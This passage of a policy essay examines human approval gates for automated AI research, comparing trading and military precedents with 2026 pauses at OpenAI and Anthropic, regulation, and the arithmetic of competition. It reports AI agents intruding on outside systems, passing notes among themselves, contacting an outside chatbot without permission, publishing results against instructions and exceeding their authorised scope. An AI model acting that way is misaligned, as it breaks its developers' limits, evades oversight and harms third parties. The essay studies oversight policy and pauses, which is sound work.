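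Governments could leave launch decisions to humans partly because they had made delay less dangerous. Submarines at sea are hard to find and could strike back days after an attack, so a president who doubts a warning can wait without giving up the ability to retaliate. The pressure to decide within minutes comes mainly from land-based missiles, which an attack might destroy in their silos.

### Why the outcomes differed

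| | Code review | Share trading | Air defence | Nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people still decide | A shrinking share of changes, often without comment | Limits and rules; individual orders no longer | When to use automatic mode, and whether to override it | Every launch |
| Can they undo a mistake? | Usually, if someone notices | Sometimes; exchanges can cancel trades | No | No |
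| Cost of waiting | Slower output | A worse price, or a lost trade | Possibly the crew's lives | Lower for states with submarines at sea |
| Pressure from rivals | Commercial | Commercial, in fractions of a second | An attacking enemy | Hostile states |
| Outside regulator | None for most software | Yes, for the whole market | None | None; some declarations between states |

The harm from waiting explains the pattern better than reversibility alone. A Patriot crew can't call back a missile that has hit, yet people kept reviewing code, where mistakes are usually easier to undo, long after armies had automated air defence. People handed individual decisions to machines where a slow answer meant a lost trade or a dead crew. Governments kept the nuclear decision with people where they had found a way to make waiting less dangerous.

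Rivalry alone doesn't explain why humans stopped approving some decisions either, since it is fiercest between nuclear powers, which still require human approval for a launch. The speed of approval seems to matter more when approving faster brings an advantage. A trading firm gains from every good order it sends before its competitors, thousands of times a day. Nobody gains from approving a nuclear launch slightly sooner on a false alarm, and not launching has been the right decision every day since 1945.

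Of the four cases, only trading has a regulator over all the competitors. Trading halts apply to everyone in a market at once, so no firm loses money to the others by stopping, as it might if it stopped alone. Four cases are too few to separate these influences properly, but they give some idea of what to look for in AI research, where people have proposed similar preset limits.

The analogy with trading is weakest when it comes to detecting problems. Everyone can see a price fall within seconds, and that simple signal can trigger a halt. If an automated researcher introduces a subtle flaw into a training method, there may be no sudden drop in any measurement to reveal it. Exchanges were also able to cancel the worst trades of May 2010 by the next day, whereas a flaw in a model can pass into the successors it helps to build. Finally, shares trade on a few exchanges that a regulator can stop,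 while AI companies do their research on private computers and can't see one another's work.

A Patriot crew has to decide before the enemy's missile arrives, whereas an AI company that is about to train a model can nearly always wait, though it loses time against its competitors. Its leaders may feel that they have no choice, but the pressure on them is commercial or strategic, and an agreement or a law could change it.

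The nuclear precedent looks the most encouraging for human approval, but it probably applies least well to AI research. Nuclear launch decisions almost never come up, and everyone hopes to refuse them. In AI research, people usually approve requests, each approval leads to a better model, and the next request soon follows. Someone approving AI research is therefore much more like a programmer clicking through permission requests than a president with the launch codes.

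When trading programs and warning computers failed, people also had evidence that the faulty part hadn't produced. Knight's old code didn't generate the emails about its error, and the faulty chip in 1980 couldn't affect the satellites that exposed it. When AI systems write the research, summarise the results and help review them, the people who approve the next model may have no independent evidence to check.

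## What AI companies did with their approval gates in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic halted or delayed parts of their own AI development at least nine times in 2026. These cases are better evidence than tabletop exercises because both companies risked losing revenue and falling behind competitors. But outsiders know about them mostly from the companies' own announcements.

In every case the company itself made the decision.

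| What stopped | Trigger | Time until the company noticed | Time until it acted | Length | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted actions during limited internal use | No dates given | No dates given | Ended several weeks before 20 July | OpenAI's post of 20 July |
| OpenAI: some frontier training | Hugging Face intrusion, 11–13 July | 9 days | 15 days at most | Two weeks | OpenAI's post of 18 August |
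| OpenAI: work on Astra below a new security standard | Tests could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability | Found in testing | By 7 August | Varied by task | OpenAI's statement to Axios, 7 August |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The intrusion and the Astra tests | As above | As above | Until 28 August | OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September |
| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, 20 September | 5 days at most | 5 days at most | Under two months for at least some of the work | OpenAI's report, by 25 September |
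| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Found in testing | Before release | Shelved | Press reports, 28 September |
| Anthropic: external cyber evaluations | Claude models entered outside systems during tests dating back to April | Up to four months | Halted on 23 July | Several weeks | Anthropic's posts of 30 July and 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Wider work on alignment and security | Not applicable | Not applicable | Several weeks | Anthropic's post of 31 August |
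| Anthropic: pre-training of its next frontier model | No particular incident | Not applicable | Not applicable | At least six weeks, from November to January | An essay by its chief executive, 30 November |

### OpenAI's pauses

The halt to the long-running model went mostly well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work alone for long periods, which the company first tried in limited, monitored internal use. When the model took unwanted actions that the usual tests had missed, OpenAI paused access. It turned the incidents into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be minor.

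Before the pause, the model had published a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, although OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 submitted one of them. The leak seems to have done no harm, but the pause couldn't undo it because OpenAI had no way to recall an idea that others were using.

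OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents. Gioino reports that those agents were taking a cyber test for which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the company's normal production safeguards would have prevented the intrusion. So OpenAI had working safeguards but had exempted a dangerous kind of work from them. Anthropic similarly ran tests without the monitoring it uses on public versions of its models, and during those tests its models entered other organisations' systems.

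OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the intrusion and to early evidence that the unreleased Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned runs stayed on hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

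Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes how the rest of the work resumed. OpenAI applied a full approval gate, assessing individual workloads before letting them restart. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. A significant number of other workloads had to wait until OpenAI had upgraded the systems they ran on.

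OpenAI also supplied the evidence for reopening the gate. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached "Critical" and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In one simulation modelled on the intrusion, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

Before the end of September, OpenAI had paused training again and shelved Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, which cited The Wall Street Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra had failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, something OpenAI had praised Astra for. A good result for one model is evidently a poor guide to the next, so reviewers can't save time by skipping generations when new ones arrive faster.

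Much of the work has since resumed. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, although it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November. The September pause covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, so at least that part must have ended. The releases don't show when training restarted, because OpenAI may have trained both models before the pause.

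Anthropic also paused some work in the summer of 2026, and mid-August comparisons that made it look less cautious than OpenAI probably missed part of its record. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position on 14 August that its most capable models needed no pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. Anthropic had halted external cyber evaluations three weeks earlier, and on 31 August it disclosed that it had also paused some training environments for several weeks.

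### Finding out too late

A company can't halt work over an incident until it learns of it. At ten times today's pace, a model generation would last 18 days, and companies took much longer than that to learn of some incidents in 2026.

| Incident | Time until the company knew | Number of 18-day generations |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, from 11 July | 9 days | 0.5 |
| An AI agent's access to an Australian government portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 days (some time in August) | 2.4 to 4.1 |
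| Claude models' access to outside systems, in tests dating back to April | Up to 120 days | Up to 6.7 |

Nine days is the best of these results, and even then the victim, Hugging Face, noticed first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. An earlier warning sign was that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, told Axios that researchers inside the AI companies were worried because the problem was older and more widespread than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

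At the tenfold pace, the company whose agent entered the Australian portal would have built at least two more generations of models before finding out. If the agent's model had been helping with that research, investigators would have had to examine every model it helped build.

The public would have learned even later. Reports of the portal incident came out on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, and between four and five of these generations would have passed in that time. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause only after it ended. A government that relied on such announcements would have been regulating models that the companies had already replaced.

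Detection times needn't stay this long. After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped the affected training run and announced a much wider pause within five days. It had expanded its monitoring over the summer, which may explain the improvement, although one case isn't enough to show that. Outside testers can help too. The UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. But faster agents also do more in a day, so if research sped up tenfold and detection times halved, each problem would still have five times as much research built on it before it was detected.

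### How Anthropic rewrote its gate

Anthropic sets out its approval process in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, the company committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic declines to promise that it will take the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while the others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

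Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay development. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless, which is when Anthropic would be most tempted to continue. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so.

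Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission. The board and the Trust must approve the decision in advance only when the case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

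Amodei and McCandlish are both co-founders of Anthropic. After the company's stock market listing in November, each co-founder held a stake worth more than $20 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The Trust can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they agree unanimously and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power to neutralise the Trust in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for a few months of tests.

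The policy's schedule also relies on fairly slow development. Anthropic publishes a full risk report every three to six months, so at the tenfold pace each report would cover five to ten generations. It asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, by which time the next generation would be finished. When the company deploys an important model internally between reports, it examines in the next report whether that decision was reasonable. This review can improve future decisions, but it can't stop the model from being used in the meantime.

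Anthropic has already found it hard to test both often and well. In 2024 it moved from comprehensive assessments every three months to every six months, or sooner after a large increase in effective compute. The three-month interval had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. Faster development would bring that problem back, and lengthening the interval again would leave more generations of models unexamined.

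Written gates also depend on staff following them. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes lapses including one in which the company used models without the safeguards it required for biological risks. Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may catch errors but isn't independent evidence about the risk from Claude.

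### Two years of progress in one

Under Anthropic's policy, a company crosses the threshold for automated AI research if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", which the policy defines as two years of progress in one.

The baseline is progress made without much help from AI. Suppose that in an ordinary year, bigger training runs and better methods each triple effective compute, so that it grows ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to achieve this.

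Anthropic also requires the new pace to be double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant AI contributions. Automation must plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a one-time doubling with no prospect of more would not count.

The definition has been hard to settle. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July, and changed this threshold in two of them. The July revision excluded a case in which research would be far slower without AI, but other obstacles cancel out the gain and the overall pace stays constant. The exclusion is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect a feedback loop, but it also shows that the company can redefine the threshold as it approaches it.

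METR estimated a speed-up of about two times, which made Anthropic's August claim of a smaller one hard to maintain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra concluded from her reading of METR's assessment and the policy that the company had crossed it.

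Anthropic had told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced in an amended prospectus that it had met it. The company based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (filing quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had concluded in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this particular model did not meet the threshold.

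The two statements are compatible, but the difference affects what Anthropic must do. Anthropic must arrange a full external review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If the company has crossed it but no existing model has, that duty may not yet apply. The promise to delay when in the lead is broader, because it also covers a model Anthropic is about to develop, but it applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

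If METR's suspicion about the July models is right, Anthropic took 118 days to recognise that it had crossed its own threshold. At the tenfold pace, six more model generations would have passed in that time. Anthropic would presumably dispute this, since it based its November decision on future models.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this level includes doing ambitious research into protecting its models from theft, logging all critical development work and having AI search the logs for problems, testing Claude's behaviour systematically, and getting outside review of its risk reports. Rodriguez writes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that the company at first said only that it was evaluating the implications.

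A fuller response came on 30 November, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next frontier model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that include alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

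To address the feedback loop, Anthropic also introduced a rule that it will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This wait is manageable when a new model is finished about every 38 days, as in mid-2026. At the tenfold pace, an 18-day generation would take 32 days if research on the next generation could not begin until the wait was over. The actual delay would be smaller, because the previous model could keep working during the wait.

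A waiting period gives people time to deliberate, but it is an approval gate only if someone can say no at the end. The rule's value will so depend on what Anthropic examines during the 14 days and whether a bad result would extend the wait.

### A safety case before training

OpenAI has proposed that a safety case should come before further frontier training runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and railways. Under the proposal, the people who want to start a run would have to show beforehand that it is safe enough, whereas in July OpenAI stopped training only after something had gone wrong.

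A safety case is difficult to write before training because the model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI concluded from its experience with its long-running model that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, and that it must learn some things from limited use. Before training, developers would have even less evidence, so the safety case would probably have to rest mainly on the claim that the training environment could contain the model however it behaved.

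That might make the process faster. If a company used the same secure environment for several runs, reviewers could reuse most of the argument and concentrate on what had changed. If reuse cut the assumed 14-day review of a training run to five days, one panel could keep up until development was 18 times as fast as in autumn 2026, instead of 6.4 times. Reviewers would still have to watch for gradual changes, because an argument that was sound for one model might not hold for a model much better at finding flaws in its environment.

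Someone also has to judge whether a safety case is good enough. If OpenAI's own leaders did so, the proposal would move the decision to an earlier and safer point, but the same people would still make it.

### Which rules reach inside a company

No American law requires a company to get an official's approval before it trains a frontier model or uses one for its own research. California's SB 53 comes closest to regulating internal use. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use internally. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that internal use, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

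That deadline runs from discovery, so it does not shorten the time a company takes to notice an incident. The definition of a critical incident is narrow, and an intrusion that injures nobody may fall outside it. California can fine a developer for breaking the safety framework it has published, but Anthropic deals with SB 53 in separate documents and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Breaking a promise in the policy is therefore not necessarily a breach of the law.

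New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours but doesn't create an approval gate for training. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mostly apply once a company places a model on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. Those duties might largely not apply to a model that a company used only to build its successors, although the EU's voluntary code of practice calls for companies to manage severe risks throughout development.

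The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September deals more directly with internal decisions. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. But it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law, although it would be breaking a public promise.

Governments can sometimes intervene without a standing rule. On 12 June the US government ordered the suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay published later that month, when the models were still unavailable. The order withdrew existing models on an official's judgement. The essay distinguishes this from a governed pause, which would apply to the next model, begin before release or at an agreed threshold, and follow a rule the company had accepted in advance. The order shows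 that the government can act quickly against a model it knows about, but unreleased models are much harder for officials to see.

Securities law may have had more effect on disclosure than any AI law. Anthropic first announced that it had crossed its research threshold in a document for investors. Five days earlier, McCandlish had deferred stating the company's position until a later report, according to ETV Bharat. A company that sells shares has to describe important risks accurately, even those it would rather not disclose. This duty protects investors, but it doesn't give them or anyone else the right to stop a training run, and a private company has no prospectus to amend.

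### Whether the gates held

The case that the gates held is stronger than a critic might expect. OpenAI kept its largest planned run waiting while it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares. In August it restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, at a level of danger it had defined in advance, which fits the description of a governed pause in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on tests alone. Legal experts had warned that a stock market listing might make Anthropic reluctant to delay risky models, yet it announced a delay to its next model 11 days after its shares began trading.

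But at least five of the nine halts followed actions a model had already taken without permission, and in several of those cases the model had reached systems outside the company. OpenAI partly intends to work this way, by trying a model in limited use, learning from what goes wrong and building better safeguards before expanding access. That is sensible when mistakes are small and model generations last months, but much riskier when several generations can pass before anyone notices a mistake.

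The halts were also short, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone decided when to stop, what to exempt, what evidence would justify restarting and how much to tell the public. By November Anthropic had given six external researchers the same access to its systems as employees, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Such researchers may discover problems sooner, but their access doesn't give them the power to stop anything.

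People inside these companies can evidently still stop important work, at least for a few weeks. It is less clear whether they would keep it stopped if the safety problem were hard to solve. OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, so even its firmest refusal set it back relatively little. A harder test would be a model that failed its review when the company had no replacement nearly ready and no other way to keep up with a competitor.

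## Whether competition would end human approval, and what could replace it

The faster research goes, the more progress a company gives up by stopping for a review. If it stops all research for d days when progress is running at S times a reference pace, it loses d × S days of progress at the reference pace. For example, a company working at ten times its autumn 2026 pace would lose 20 weeks of progress at the autumn 2026 pace if it stopped all research for a two-week review.

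A company's lead over its rivals, which might give it time for human review, also shrinks in calendar time as research speeds up. Dario Amodei of Anthropic estimates that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a rival is three months behind at the pace of autumn 2026, and both companies then work ten times as fast, the rival needs nine days to reach the point where the leader is now.

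The table extends this example to other speeds. In each case, the leader stops all research for 14 days while the rival continues. The numbers are illustrative calculations, not a published forecast.

| Speed of both companies, relative to autumn 2026 | Lead before the stop | Progress forgone, at the autumn 2026 pace | Position after the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 days | 2 weeks | 77 days ahead |
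| 2 | 45 days | 4 weeks | 31 days ahead |
| 5 | 18 days | 10 weeks | 4 days ahead |
| 10 | 9 days | 20 weeks | 5 days behind |
| 26 | 3.5 days | 52 weeks | 10.5 days behind |

After one stop, the leader is still ahead only if both companies run at less than 6.5 times the pace of autumn 2026 (the 91-day lead divided by the 14-day stop). But the leader would have to stop for approval repeatedly. At twice the autumn 2026 pace, a generation takes three months, and a leader that stopped once per generation would still be ahead after three stops but would fall behind with the fourth, about 14 months in.

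### When a gate costs less

The calculation assumes that all work stops, which is rarely true. During Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, older models can still work on successors. The new model can also do security and safety research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026).

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using the AI Futures Project's model. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout the period of fastest progress, the superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training, with other research continuing, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These are medians from one group's uncertain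 model. They suggest that a partial gate would set the company back very little but would also do little to slow AI down. Its main benefit would be giving people two weeks to study the model.

A leader could also stop for longer without losing its lead if it alone had automated its research. Suppose it works ten times as fast while its rival stays at the autumn 2026 pace. After 30 days the leader has made 300 days of progress and the rival 30, so a three-month lead has grown to about a year. A two-week stop would reduce that lead by only two weeks. But if the rival then reached the same speed, the remaining lead would shrink to about five weeks, and the leader might not know in advance that this would happen. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was also seeing early signs of self-improvement, Freedom Bunker reports.

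Falling a few days behind might not hurt much commercially, since few customers change supplier every week. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) still described Anthropic as winning the race that September. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning its latest delay made headlines, although index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons. The danger is greater if a small lead can decide something permanently. At the tenfold pace, a developer five days behind would lack seven weeks of progress at the autumn 2026 rate, which could matter a great deal to a military.

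Skipping a review can also delay a company. Fortune (2026) reports that the June suspension of Anthropic's two most powerful models lasted several weeks, and that American officials later forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. If an incident would stop a company's work for 60 days, a 14-day review that reliably prevented it would save time on average whenever the chance of the incident was above 23%. This calculation leaves out the harm to other people, who would suffer much of the damage from a serious accident, so a company that considers only its own losses will review too little.

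Legal liability can shift some of that cost back to the company. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with safety laws. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but thinks liability alone can't ensure safety.

Finally, if both companies stopped for two weeks, the leader would keep the same lead, but getting both to stop is difficult. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to prisoners who would all gain by cooperating but each have a reason not to. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. One company's carelessness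 could therefore weaken safety requirements at others.

Competition therefore threatens long approval steps that one company imposes only on itself much more than it threatens short ones or those that bind every competitor. This is why the debate shifted in 2026 from what each company should do to whether governments should slow them all.

### Who wants to slow down, and by how much

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. It suggested agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that he saw no chance of a slowdown and doubted the call was genuine.

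The following month, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. The letter also doesn't say when anyone should use the tools to slow research down.

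In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was already speeding up AI research and because a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thought delaying critical levels of capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent the time making models safer. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordinating among democracies, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian states.

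Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to admit evaluators too. Amodei had warned that companies would need government help to coordinate legally, but Altman saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported evaluators but didn't want a handful of organisations to control the frontier. Elon Musk had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-wide standards body to test the models (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

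The agreement among these executives made some people more suspicious. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was ahead and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that applies equally to everyone preserves the leader's position, so Amodei's proposal could serve Anthropic's interests even if he is sincere. This possible conflict of interest makes it more important that someone else sets the rules, but it doesn't reduce the danger.

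According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Donald Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, takes a position between these camps. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan take the companies' predictions of full automation seriously but warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other large benefits. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, especially if governments regulate badly. They still want preparation to begin now, because their preferred form of pacing would otherwise be impossible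 later. They favour measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless.

The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls this "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the last stretch of development should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

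Much of the disagreement between Amodei and the AI Futures Project is about how long it would take to make advanced AI safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, far more than the American lead over China, so a deal with China is probably unavoidable. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. If they failed, he would resume it as slowly as competition allowed. Even Amodei's "extra year or two" is longer than American companies' lead, which he thinks is six to 12 months. That helps explain why he also wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which could widen the lead.

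### Deciding something other than each case

If people can't approve every consequential step, they can still set the rules in advance, judge a few selected cases, or check that others are keeping an agreement, depending on the proposal.

| Substitute | What people still decide | How fast it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability gains | The size of the limit and any changes to it | Immediately, if measurements are current | Capability rises in ways the measure misses |
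| Conditions fixed in advance | The trigger and its consequences | As soon as someone detects the trigger | The danger takes a form nobody foresaw |
| AI review with referral | Which kinds of case to refer, and the referred cases | Seconds for routine cases, longer for the rest | The reviewer has the same flaws as the system it reviews |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether the company is following its rules | Days to weeks | They find a problem but can't stop the work |
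| Verified agreement | The terms and the response to cheating | Slow to negotiate; enforcement depends on detection | A party cheats faster than inspectors can notice |

### A limit on speed

Amodei wants a law that would keep a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities out of research on more capable successors for 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extended the wait. A 60-day halt to all research would use up two thirds of a three-month lead at the autumn 2026 pace, and more than the whole lead at twice that pace. A waiting period would use up less of the lead, because older models could keep working, but even that loss could explain why Anthropic adopted only 14 days by itself and wants a law to impose the longer wait on everyone.

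A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of the feedback loop a year. Ord's analysis of such loops implies that growth then couldn't become infinite in a finite time. The wait wouldn't limit how much each round achieved, but the limit on capability gains that Chan and colleagues suggest would. For example, allowing one generation, or six months of progress at the reference pace, every three months would hold progress to twice that pace.

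Companies could get around a rule that covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. If a company released ten internal updates that each added a tenth of a generation, perhaps none would count. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the 60- to 90-day wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Even then, the wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by only about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

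The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's current 14-day wait is hopelessly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. One wait per generation would then add up to only 12 weeks.

Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure capability. But better software lets the same chips do more research. If software efficiency doubled every four and a half months, a fixed limit would allow about six times as much AI labour after a year, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

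### Conditions fixed in advance

People can also decide beforehand what should happen if AI reaches a certain level, much as stock exchanges set how far prices must fall before trading halts. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds at which automated research probably becomes severely risky. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

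This approach would let legislators deliberate at their normal speed. It might also be easier for a company to accept than a halt, because it could keep using its staff and chips. But someone would have to decide which research was risky. A better method for supervising AI might also make the next model more capable, and a company under pressure could easily label such work as safety research. Tech Trenches raises the same objection to Anthropic's 14-day rule, under which Anthropic itself decides how to distinguish the two kinds of work.

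Amodei proposes that a government agency set capability thresholds and block the training or use of models that cross them without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. Lifland expects disputes about individual models under any rules, because the science of assessing AI risks is still weak. A rule can establish in advance that crossing a threshold requires a review, but people may still have to judge the result quickly.

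Officials would also need to know when a company had crossed a threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce confidential reports on the catastrophic risks of models in internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If AI progress were ten times as fast as in autumn 2026, 72 hours would bring as much progress as a month at the earlier pace. Officials would still learn of an incident far sooner than if they waited for the company's next public risk report.

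### AI reviewers and the cases they refer

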